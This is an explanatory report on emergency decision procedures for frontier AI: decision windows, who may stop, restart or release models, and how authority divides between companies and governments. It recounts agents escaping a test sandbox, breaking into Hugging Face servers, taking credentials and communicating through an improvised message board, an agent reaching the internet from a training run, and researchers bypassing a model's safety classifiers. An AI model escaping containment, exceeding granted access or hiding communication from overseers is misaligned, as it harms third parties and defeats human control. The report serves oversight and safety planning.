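# Decision procedures for urgent, high-stakes choices about advanced AI

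## List the decisions and measure the time available

A decision procedure for emergencies is a set of rules, written beforehand, that settles who decides, on what evidence, how fast, and what happens if nobody does. Stock exchanges use such rules to halt trading, and nuclear plants use them to shut down reactors. Companies that build advanced AI have had less practice with them. Their products now include agents, programs in which an AI model uses software tools to work through a long task on its own. In July 2026, agents under test at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, got out of their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In September, another OpenAI agent reached the internet from a training run without permission, and staff needed about two and a half hours to stop it.

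### Three decisions

People in these situations face some mix of three decisions: whether to pause a system, whether to deploy it, and whether to escalate the problem.

A pause halts the training, testing or use of an AI system pending a review of whether to resume. Pauses can be narrow or broad. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the models OpenAI meant to release, while its largest planned training run stayed on hold. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company paused all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models after the September incident. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая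 за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. OpenAI had decided not to resume training the model behind the incident.

Deployment means putting a model to use, either inside the company (internal deployment) or with customers (release). Senior managers typically decide on a release under a frontier safety framework, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. This is the company's published policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards, and who makes that judgment. Internal deployment has revealed unexpected problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that during limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, staff saw failures that the company's earlier tests had not captured. They paused access and restored part of it only after building new tests and closer monitoring.

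Escalation passes a problem to people with more authority, inside the company or in government. Anyone can face the decision to escalate, from a researcher who notices something odd to a chief executive considering whether to call a minister. In mid-2025, companies had no shared trigger for escalation, meaning an observation, agreed in advance, that requires a stated action or decision. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should set off an emergency response, and no common approach to escalation across the companies' frameworks. Officials who receive the news may then have to decide whether to order a pause. Stan notes that one bill before the US Congress would let the Homeland Security secretary order a dangerous system slowed or shut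 down, while another would leave that power with the companies.

Some of these steps are reversible, meaning people can undo them with tolerable losses. A pause usually is, because the company can restart the work after losing some time and money. A release through the company's own servers is partly reversible, because the company can withdraw the model but can't undo what users have already done with it. Releasing the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) is irreversible. Once other people hold copies, the weights "cannot be 'unreleased'", as Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) put it in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, a study of how ready the US government is for AI threats to national security.

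A company deciding whether to stop a system can make a false stop, which halts a safe system, or a missed stop, which lets a dangerous one continue. If it has the same evidence but guards harder against one of these errors, it will make more of the other.

### From minutes to weeks

The time available varies widely between these decisions. For a running agent it may be minutes. In the September incident, an alert fired about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query to an outside chatbot, and the agent could send more with every further minute. For a release it may be weeks. OpenAI concluded on 7 August that its model Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, and was pausing parts of the work while still planning to release the model eventually, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Government decisions would often fall between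 the two. Wasil and colleagues sketch a federal response to runaway AI research in which officials halt the system's development, secure its weights and convene experts within the first 48 hours.

A procedure built for one of these speeds will fail at another. Nobody can assemble a review board in twelve minutes, and it would be strange to let whoever is on call decide a product launch. So the first step for each decision is to work out how long there is to make it.

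### The decision window

The decision window is the time left to decide before harm becomes impossible to prevent, after subtracting the time needed to pass on the news and to act:

**decision window = time until harm is irreversible − time to relay the news − time to act**

Each of the three terms is either measured from the alert or is time that someone must spend after it. The subtraction matters because people under pressure tend to quote only the first term. They may say "We have four hours" when the harm is four hours away and the time left to decide is shorter.

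A fictitious example with made-up numbers shows how to calculate the time available to decide. At 02:10 on a Saturday, an alert shows that agents running on a company's newest, internally deployed model have reached an outside server without authorisation. An irreversible step, such as copying the model's weights to that server, could happen by 06:10. Telling the decision owner, the named person who has the authority to decide and answers for the decision, takes 20 minutes, and shutting the agents down takes 40. Subtracting that hour from the four available leaves three hours to decide.

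| Time on Saturday | What happens |
|---|---|
| 02:10 | The alert fires |
| 02:30 | The news reaches the decision owner |
| 05:30 | Last moment at which an order to shut down can still work |
| 06:10 | An irreversible step could have happened |

The company also plans to release the same model to the public on Tuesday. The alert therefore affects all three decisions, which have different deadlines. The pause has to happen by 05:30. The decision about the release can wait until the working week, unless the release will go ahead by default if nobody cancels it. Escalation to the government or to the owner of the outside server has its own deadline, which is earlier if they also need time to act.

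In a real incident, all of these terms would be less certain. The time until harm is irreversible is the hardest to know, because it depends on what the agents do next and because the alert may come late. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the dates for July. Agents had regained internet access by 8 July and were running commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, but the alert that led OpenAI to discover this came on 19 July. For the credentials the agents had taken by then, the time to act had run out about a week before anyone at OpenAI knew there was a decision to make, so reducing that part of the harm would have required faster detection rather than faster decisions.

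The relay ends when a person who can order a stop understands what has happened. The same incident suggests that this takes more than having the right telephone numbers. In late May, an OpenAI team had seen cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using an improvised message board. More than a month later, the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the board or understand what the communication between agents meant. In September, a staff member acknowledged the alert within three minutes, but an acknowledgement shows only that somebody has read the message.

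Acting on a decision also takes time. The September training run failed to stop automatically, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. Some of that time went on indecision, since NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI on "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". The published accounts don't separate the time spent deciding from the time spent acting. If shutdown alone took that long in the invented incident, the window would shrink from three hours to one hour and ten minutes. There may also be no single switch, because large models run across many data centres, as Stan points out, and a company may not control all of them.

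Engineering can greatly shorten this last term. In November 2026 OpenAI announced Control Room, a central service that every research job must consult before a model produces output for it. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how it works. Each job carries an identifier, and a stop order marks that identifier as terminated. Within 35 seconds at most, the software that runs the model refuses all further requests from that job. With such a system the invented company would have almost three hours and forty minutes to decide. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds begin only when someone or something has decided to intervene, and that OpenAI has released no independent measurements of the system's performance. Cutting off a model's output also does not stop software that an agent has already left running on somebody else's server.

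### Plan on the pessimistic estimate

Because all three terms are uncertain, planners should use the earliest plausible time for the irreversible step and the slowest plausible times for relay and action. The invented incident already uses such figures. Suppose the security team's best guesses (also invented) instead put the irreversible step at 10:00, with ten minutes to relay the news and fifteen to shut down. The window would then be nearly seven and a half hours, and a team relying on that estimate could still be discussing what to do when the real window closed at 05:30.

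It is safer to underestimate the window than to overestimate it. People who underestimate it decide sooner than they had to, on thinner evidence, and may pause a safe system, but they can review that pause on Saturday afternoon. People who overestimate it may decide too late to have any effect. Delays also tend to occur together, because the small hours of a weekend slow down both the telephone chain and the shutdown. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that one step will go quickly enough to make up for a delay in another.

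The estimate should be a bad case that has some basis, such as the slowest result from a series of drills. Assuming the worst imaginable value for every term gives a window of zero for every alert, and if a company stops everything at every alert, its staff will soon ignore alerts. Where even a reasonable bad case leaves no time for a person to think, that step should be automated. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) warns that some losses of control could unfold faster than people can make decisions. For accidental ones, it proposes circuit-breakers, which are automatic interventions, set up in advance, that quickly interrupt the dangerous activity and are easy to reset.

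### Why settle matters in advance

Three hours is enough time to make a decision, but probably not enough to also work out who is entitled to make it and what would count as a good reason for it. That is the basic case for settling those questions beforehand.

One advantage of agreeing in advance is that there is less to bargain over during the incident. A stop will hurt somebody's interests, and that person will usually be on the call. Wasil and colleagues imagine a safety team asking for AI research to slow down or pause while oversight catches up, and company leaders refusing because a less careful rival might get there first. The scenario is not evidence of how leaders behave, but the pressure it describes is real. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that at a staff meeting in September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam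 Altman, discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies, and that agreement among them may be hard to reach. Terms are easier to agree on while nobody knows whose product they will delay. In the invented incident, the manager in charge of Tuesday's launch would probably have accepted a rule about unauthorised outside connections if asked in March, but at three o'clock on Saturday morning has a reason to look for exceptions. An advance agreement only helps if that manager cannot reopen it during the incident.

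Preparation also reduces the need to improvise. Wasil and colleagues recommend agreed "red lines" that activate an emergency plan, a staffed hotline, a clear division of duties between agencies, and regular drills to test these arrangements. Somani and colleagues similarly ask AI developers to define escalation protocols and hold regular exercises. The September incident lends some support to these recommendations. Detection worked and acknowledgement was quick, but the run continued for over two hours while staff were unsure whether they were supposed to end it.

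The remaining argument concerns accountability. If a rule names the decision owner and the trigger, people can check afterwards whether the owner followed it. Without such a rule, investigators can only consider whether somebody's judgement was reasonable, and they nearly always conclude that it was. OpenAI had said in August that staff should pause an activity if they could not clear a top-priority alert within 30 minutes, so outsiders have at least one standard for judging the two and a half hours in September.

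The case against listing decisions in advance is that people write rules for the crisis they expect and then face a different one. OpenAI, for example, had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and its leading training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, but the July break-in came out of cybersecurity evaluations. In August the company concluded that it needed an approach that went beyond its Preparedness Framework. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that their own scenarios are illustrative, since reality never conforms to a scenario perfectly.

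A wrong rule can do more damage than no rule. Gruetzemacher separates accidental loss of control, which ends once people break the link between the systems involved, from adversarial loss of control, in which an AI system works against the people trying to contain it. A quick automatic stop followed by a quick restart suits an accident but could be disastrous against an adversary, because lifting the containment before removing the threat brings back the original danger. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found that the literature has no agreed meaning for "loss of control", and warn that this invites "crying wolf" over minor events and makes real early warnings harder to recognise. A rule that used "loss of control" as its trigger without defining it would have both problems.

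These objections apply most to rules that depend on a diagnosis, such as whether the agents are malfunctioning or scheming, because the diagnosis will often be wrong or come too late. A rule can instead depend on what an agent has done or can reach. "Agents have reached an outside server without authorisation" is a usable trigger at 02:10 even if nobody can say why they did it. Stix and colleagues' proposals similarly focus on where a company uses an AI system, what the system can affect and what permissions it has, because researchers still understand its inner capabilities and tendencies poorly. A rule can also name the decision owner and set a deadline for the decision, since both remain useful across very different emergencies. The right containment measure varies more from one emergency to another, and Somani and colleagues ask for measures that are flexible as well as rapid.

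The evidence that detailed planning helps is thin. Nobody appears to have compared AI companies that planned in detail with companies that did not, the proposals rest largely on analogy with terrorism, pandemics and cyberattacks, and the best-documented incidents come from one company's account of itself. Still, a company can write down a name, a trigger and a deadline in a few meetings and revise them after every drill, whereas working them out during an incident uses up the time available to act.

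## Name who decides inside the company

Once a company knows how long it has to decide, it must name who will decide. More warning is of little use unless somebody has the authority to act on it. After the July break-in, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in this replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Anyone with the authority to order a stop would have had ample time to do so. In September, staff had an early alert but were unsure whether to end the run.

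### Four powers

Authority over a risky AI system includes four powers, and a company can give each of them to a different person:

- **Stop:** order a pause.
- **Extend:** keep the pause going after a first short period.
- **Restart:** end the pause and let the work resume.
- **Release:** make the model available to customers.

The powers differ in how quickly someone has to use them and in how much harm a mistake does. A stop may have to happen within minutes, and a false stop that lasts an hour does little harm, so it makes sense to give this power to the people who see the alert first. A longer pause does more harm, which is a reason to have someone more senior confirm the stop. A restart is rarely urgent. If the alert was right, restarting brings the danger back, so the person who orders it should first see evidence that the cause is gone. A release is the hardest to undo, and managers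 usually know its date weeks ahead, so they have time to consult others.

Giving the powers to stop and to restart to different people also limits conflicts of interest. The manager of a product launch could safely hold the power to stop, having no motive to overuse it, but should not hold the power to restart, because they may want to restart too soon. An engineer who ordered the stop may be too reluctant to restart, because a quick restart can look like an admission of error.

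OpenAI's monitor for long-running agents already separates the power to pause from the power to restart. According to OpenAI, the monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who may let the model continue if the alarm turns out to be false. This is sensible for everyday false alarms, but after a serious alert it would let the person who most wants the task finished decide whether to restart.

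### One person, a committee or a board

Having a single decision owner is the fastest of the three options, since one person can act as soon as they understand the alert. But the company then depends on what that person knows, what they stand to lose and whether they are awake.

A committee can combine knowledge of security, research and law, and can keep any one member's interests from dominating. But somebody has to assemble it, and its members may all work for the executive whose plans they are judging. A board is under less pressure to launch but has less direct knowledge of the facts. When OpenAI made its board's Safety and Security Committee independent, it appointed Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning, as chair, alongside a retired general, the chief executive of Quora and a former general counsel of Sony. The company's leaders brief the committee on safety evaluations for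 major releases, so the committee gets much of its information from the people it oversees.

In the invented incident, the company has three hours to decide. A committee might manage a phone call in that time, but a full board probably would not. The decision to stop therefore needs a single owner. A committee is better suited to advising on the restart and the release, and a board to reviewing those decisions.

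Some organisations give every member of a group a veto. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, a paper on control over frontier AI, cite the poll before a rocket launch, in which a "no-go" from any station delays the launch. Vetoes lead to fewer missed stops but more false ones. They work when waiting is safe, as it usually is before a restart or a release. Requiring everyone's consent to stop a system would be dangerous, because a single reluctant member could keep it running.

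### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI does not give its safety advisers a veto. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, assesses a model's capabilities and the risks that remain after safeguards, and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. The company's leadership appoints the group's members and chair, and can decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster".

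Under the framework's fast track, the advisory group handles the report urgently, and its chair coordinates an immediate response with the leadership. The framework sets no time limit for either step. It also names no deputy and has no rule for when the chief executive cannot be reached, beyond the general option of designating someone else.

The power to stop sits much lower in the company. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, describes an incident response plan in which staff judge how severe a problem is and notify the appropriate teams, and response teams contain it. The 30-minute rule for pausing after an uncleared alert comes with a monitoring requirement, which OpenAI said in August covers all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as its Sol model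 use tools. CIOL reports that either a researcher or a monitoring system can order a stop under Control Room, the service that cuts off a job's access to a model.

These arrangements are still changing. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, much of which dates to 2023, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal deployment, and another before release. The advisory group and the board committee keep their roles, but OpenAI writes only that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the group, so an outsider cannot tell from the document which decisions the group must review.

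### Who decides at other companies

Other companies differ mainly in how much they disclose. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria taken largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The scores involve some subjective judgement and measure written commitments, which may differ from practice.

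Under its policy before a February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a Responsible Scaling Officer who approved relevant training and deployment decisions. The officer and the chief executive received the reports on capabilities and safeguards and shared their decisions with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer was supposed to make decisions or challenge the people who did. Anthropic also promised to develop emergency procedures for pausing training, restricting access and responding to security incidents.

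Google DeepMind referred only to "appropriate corporate governance bodies", without identifying who would respond in an emergency. Microsoft delegated risk management to designated senior executives and made its framework subject to independent internal audit. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, was the only one of the 12 companies with a dedicated risk committee of managers. Its members were the general counsel and three executives responsible for AI or technology risk.

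The companies had prepared better for planned decisions than for urgent ones. Ten of the 12 scored at least 50% for their rules on whether to go ahead with development or deployment. But five companies, including Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta, scored 10% or less for their escalation procedures.

Their provisions for pausing were also weak. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies had no clear, binding commitment to halt development if safeguards proved insufficient. Four scored 50%, the highest mark any company received:

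- OpenAI committed to halting development at its "Critical" capability level, but did not address withdrawing models already in use.
- Anthropic committed to pausing the training of more capable models, with vaguer wording about models already deployed.
- Meta committed to stopping development if its safeguards failed, but only for models that "uniquely enable" a threat.
- xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system".

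Most of the other eight scored 25% or less. Stelling and colleagues often could not tell from the frameworks who made the final decision or held a veto.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. Free Press Journal reports that when Astra appeared to be near that level in August, OpenAI paused a significant number of workloads until they could meet a tougher security standard. Outsiders can't easily judge whether this partial pause honoured the commitment, because the framework left OpenAI to specify the safeguards later.

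### A pause that junior staff can start

One way to combine speed with senior control is a tiered pause, in which junior staff can start a pause and longer pauses need higher approval. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes one for a hypothetical US government project to build AI that matches humans at every cognitive task. It works as follows:

1. Any member of the technical staff who suspects an extreme and imminent risk can halt a training run at once. One designated colleague carries out the order.
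2. Within about an hour, the staff member sends a written justification to the teams responsible for compliance and risk monitoring.
3. If those teams find the threat credible, it goes to the project's board and a senior government official within several more hours.
4. The board decides whether to extend the pause or resume. Before training resumes, the technical team must present a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

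Senior staff would take turns as the designated colleague. Whoever was on duty would have no contact with the model, so that it could not talk them out of stopping it. A company could copy most of this scheme, with its chief executive or a board committee at the top, but it would need at least two people on duty, since one person would be a single point of failure.

The main objection is that an employee could use the power to pause for sabotage, or out of excessive caution. Hastings-Woodhouse considers a milder version in which staff can only request a pause, which the compliance or risk team must review quickly. She notes that this might be too slow if control could be lost within minutes, a possibility experts disagree about. Requiring senior approval after the first hour limits the damage a malicious or mistaken employee can do. Repeated short pauses could still add up, so a company would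 need to review how employees use the power.

### Why permission to stop may not be enough

Factories have long given workers this kind of power. At Toyota, anyone on a production line who suspects a quality or safety problem can pull the andon cord, which stops production while staff deal with it. Rosenbacke and colleagues stress the rule that nobody may punish a worker for pulling the cord. In construction and manufacturing, stop-work authority lets employees raise safety concerns and refuse dangerous work without fear of retaliation.

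Hastings-Woodhouse calls broad authority to raise concerns "a common and effective practice", but gives no figures on how often workers pull the cord or stop a job. In aviation, she writes, simulations and real events show that communication failures, particularly from junior to senior crew, often cause accidents, and airlines now train junior crew to be assertive. She also reports that several US government agencies have channels for staff to dissent from official decisions, but fear of retaliation has often deterred people from using them. Retaliation has occasionally occurred even though most of the agencies forbid it.

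An AI engineer would have similar reasons to hesitate. The evidence will often be ambiguous, colleagues may disagree about how dangerous the system is, and a stop interrupts expensive work. Existing law offers limited protection. In *Whirlpool v. Marshall* (1980), the US Supreme Court upheld workers' right to refuse a task if they reasonably fear death or serious injury. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the ruling protects people who refuse to do their own work, but the engineer would be halting everyone's.

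Company policies can fill part of that gap, but few did so in 2025. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic and G42 at 90% for encouraging staff to speak up, and most of the other companies at 10% or less. Anthropic promised to protect people who report violations of its policy from retaliation. OpenAI had a policy for raising concerns, but its framework contained no such promise. Some of these policies offer anonymity, but that does little for an on-call engineer whose name is on the rota. That engineer needs an explicit promise that the company will not punish a stop made in good faith, and probably needs to see the company keep that promise after a stop that proves unnecessary.

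### Test the arrangement before relying on it

Written powers can exist without anyone being able to use them. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that any company claiming to have control should publish four things:

- a named person who owns the decision and can explain it afterwards
- the date on which the arrangement took effect, or will
- a number that outsiders can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge
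- a stop that people have used or tested under independent observation, or an admission that there has been none

They prefer to count changed decisions rather than stops, because many stops may mean either that supervisors are alert or that the company lets too many problems develop.

Naming one owner risks making that person a scapegoat for a failure that many people shared. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore also record who supplied the evidence, who objected and how the owner answered. A later review would judge whether the owner disclosed the evidence and answered warnings, not the outcome. The researchers draw on practice in other fields and on governance theory, and acknowledge that the theory does not prove their measures will work.

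By this test, OpenAI's published arrangements are incomplete. The framework has a date and identifies the chief executive as the final decision-maker, but the test requires a named person, not just an office. OpenAI has also stopped real work several times in 2026. The number is missing, however. According to CIOL, the company has not disclosed how often it has used Control Room to end jobs or how many of those stops followed false alerts. When OpenAI revised its framework in 2025, it prioritised continuous adversarial testing of its safeguards over safety drills. Such testing can show whether a safeguard works, but not whether a tired employee knows they are allowed to use it. Nvidia, by contrast, committed to regular safety drills.

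### The powers in the invented incident

The invented company could divide its powers like this:

| Power | Who holds it | Deputies, in order | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop for up to four hours | On-call safety engineer, alone or at any employee's request | Second on-call engineer | Nobody |
| Extend the pause | Head of safety, who is the decision owner | Head of security, then general counsel | Chief executive, with a written report to the board |
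| Restart | Chief executive, after advice from the safety committee | Chief operating officer | Board |
| Release | Chief executive, after advice from the safety committee | None | Board |

A real company would put names and telephone numbers next to the titles. The first pause lasts four hours because shutdown takes 40 minutes. A one-hour pause ordered at 02:10 would be due for renewal only 20 minutes after the agents stopped.

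If the engineer orders the pause at 02:10, the agents are off by 02:50 and the head of safety only has to decide whether to keep them off. If the engineer hesitates, the head of safety can order the stop instead and has from 02:30 to 05:30 to decide. The manager of Tuesday's launch, who is not in the table, may ask for a stop, as anyone may, but cannot end one.

The head of safety may be on a plane or asleep with the phone off, so at 02:10 the company calls the head and both deputies at the same time. At 02:30, authority passes to the person highest on the list who has answered and understood the alert. If the company called them one after another and allowed 20 minutes for each, the second deputy would take charge at 03:10, 40 minutes into the three-hour window.

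A deputy who takes over keeps the authority until they explicitly hand it back. Otherwise the head of safety could join the call at 03:30 and reverse an order without having heard the reasons for it. Deputies also need the same system permissions as the head of safety, and it helps if one of them lives in another time zone.

Fewer deputies have the power to restart than to extend a pause, and none has the power to release. The company loses time if nobody is available to restart or release. But the agents keep running if nobody can order a stop, so the on-call engineer can still order one when all three people on the list fail to answer.

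## Divide authority between companies and governments

A company's internal arrangements fail if its leaders refuse to stop a dangerous system, or if only outsiders have seen the evidence. A government may then want to overrule the company. The US government did so in June 2026, when it forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models about a day after receiving a warning. *How a warning from Amazon* (Nolan, 2026) describes this as the first time the government used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

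### The Fable 5 order

Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 were versions of one system, which was good enough at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities to help attackers as well as defenders. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure operators. It released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, with classifiers (programs that screen requests) diverting questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. A source close to the company, quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, said Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and heard no objection.

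Two days later Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told the White House that its researchers had got past the safeguards. Events then moved quickly (times are US Eastern):

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 11 June, evening | Amazon warns senior officials; at least five other companies call that evening or the next morning |
| Friday 12 June, early | Officials spend hours asking Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 |
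| 13:00 | By Anthropic's account, officials give it 90 minutes to take both models down |
| About 17:30 | The White House sends a letter putting both models under export controls |
| About 22:00 | Users lose access to Fable 5 |
| 26 June | The Commerce Department clears Mythos 5 for a small set of approved organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

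The controls barred every foreign national from using the models, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of powers to interrupt AI systems, reports that Anthropic regained permission to offer them 18 days later, after training a classifier to block the bypass.

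### Conflicting accounts

Officials and Anthropic disagree about how much warning the company had and how serious the problem was. The government's version comes partly from a Politico report relayed by DigitalToday and partly from an online post by David Sacks, a White House AI adviser.

| Question | The government's side | Anthropic's side |
|---|---|---|
| How long did Anthropic have? | Officials first asked it to withdraw the models within 24 hours | Officials gave it 90 minutes |
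| What did officials tell it? | A trusted partner had found a way round the safeguards | There was a national security threat, with no further details |
| How serious was the bypass? | Serious enough to act on, after a review by the National Security Agency | Narrow, and possible with other public models |
| Why did talks fail? | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model | The government demanded a measure out of proportion to the problem |

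Both deadlines may be real. Officials could have asked for withdrawal within 24 hours and then shortened the deadline when Amodei refused. The disagreement over the bypass is harder to settle, because most of the people describing it are anonymous and have a stake in the answer. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. She said Amazon's researchers had asked the kind of questions that ordinary defenders ask, though Anthropic had shown her the report.

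Nolan also cites a report by the news site Semafor that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used the bypass. That would make a short deadline much easier to defend. Semafor could not establish what evidence the officials had, and Anthropic said the White House never raised the matter with the company.

### Authority, evidence and review

It is still unclear who had the authority to issue the order. The Commerce Department issued it, citing national security powers, but Perez notes that the government has not published the order or stated its legal basis. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed earlier that month, did not provide that basis. It does not name anyone who may halt a deployment, and its section on frontier models states that nothing in that section authorises compulsory licensing or approval before release.

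Export controls were also a poor fit for the problem. They restrict who may receive a technology, but officials were worried about what the model would do for anyone who got round its safeguards. As written, the order would still have let American users bypass those safeguards, but in practice it cut off everyone, including people with no interest in cyberattacks. Al Carns, a British MP, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5.

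The government had Amazon's findings and the National Security Agency's review of them. Anthropic obtained Amazon's report at some point, but says it never received a specific national security finding. A company can't fix a fault, or show that it is minor, if nobody will describe it. Some intelligence has to stay secret, but officials could have shown it to Anthropic staff with security clearance.

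No judge or independent panel appears to have examined the order. Anthropic's senior technical staff flew to Washington that weekend and negotiated with the officials who had imposed it. The best defence of acting without a hearing is that one might have taken longer than an attacker needed, but a judge can also review an order after it takes effect. An emergency order could expire after a few days unless a judge confirmed it, much as a junior employee's pause inside a company lapses unless someone senior extends it.

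### Legal powers in December 2026

No US federal law says who may stop an AI system or on what evidence. The government can still use export controls and pressure companies informally. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to vetted organisations, as the government had requested. Stratfor quotes the company's objection that such a process should not become "the long-term default". OpenAI complied, although Perez finds that the request rested only on voluntary agreements.

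The administration has since made this practice more formal. Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that Executive Order 14409 told national security agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and a framework through which developers may ask whether an unreleased model is covered. In June, an administration official told Axios that any model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the government before release. Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress. Its article *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, could not establish which models the framework covers, who may read it, or whether it stops companies from sharing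 models with other governments.

Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have also signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on internal controls. They met officials on 3 December to set dates, which CNA (2026) lists:

- **By 31 December 2026:** form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for keeping models from entering digital or technical systems in unexpected ways.
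- **By 31 January 2027:** have minimum standards for internal controls in place, and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance.

These steps may give outsiders better evidence of danger, but none of them lets an official stop a model.

State laws mostly require companies to give the authorities information. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the main ones. California's SB 53 requires a report within 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. Both make large developers publish a safety framework and follow it. Perez found no state AI law that gives officials the power to interrupt a running system.

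Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Article 93 lets it request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and Article 101 lets it fine a provider that does not comply. These measures mainly concern models on the EU market, and Article 93 does not expressly mention halting a training run.

### What a stopping law needs to settle

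Perez argues that people who talk about a "kill switch" treat stopping as an engineering problem, when most of the difficulty is legal and institutional. He sets out four questions for lawmakers:

1. What can anyone technically interrupt?
2. Who may stop which part?
3. What evidence justifies a stop?
4. Whose knowledge counts, both in making the decision and in reviewing it?

In the Fable 5 order, only the first question had a clear answer, and even there the company could not carry out the order as written. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to halt high-risk systems with a "stop" button or similar control, but Perez objects that such requirements rarely specify who may use it, when, or who is responsible for a failure to act.

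He surveyed 40 AI laws, standards and other instruments from the US, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements on stopping. None fully explained how the parties should coordinate a stop, what evidence they must preserve, or when the system may run again. The staged return of Fable 5, which depended on a tested fix, dealt with restarting better than any of the written rules did.

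Perez also had two language models from different companies classify some 1,400 incidents of AI harm. In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents he retained, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional authority for economic, informational and social harms, and mostly the technical means for physical harms and AI agents. These results depend on how accurately the models read the incident descriptions, but they suggest that giving officials a new power would do little about runaway agents unless companies also had to ensure that those agents could be stopped.

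Perez's proposed law would therefore start with a duty to maintain the means of halting an agent at every point where that is possible. Officials would gain emergency authority over infrastructure, which matters when an agent is running on machines its developer doesn't control. Supervisors and independent evaluators would have an enforceable right to the evidence. Perez also asks for safeguards in case the stop fails, because he considers failure normal in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another.

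### Proposals for a power to block

*US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models* (Turan, 2026) describes a June essay in which Amodei wrote that officials should be able to block or reverse the release of models that fail mandatory safety tests. Two days after the essay, the government used a power of this kind in an order against his company, Anthropic. Anthropic accepted the principle but said the power should be exercised through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

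In a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes five principles for legislation. Three cover risk assessments, testing and evaluators who work inside the companies. The other two are "speed limits" to prevent AI systems from fully taking over the development of their successors, and wider control over the pace of progress. Enforcing these two would mean controlling training as well as release. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the audits but asks who would carry them out and what would happen to a company that failed one.

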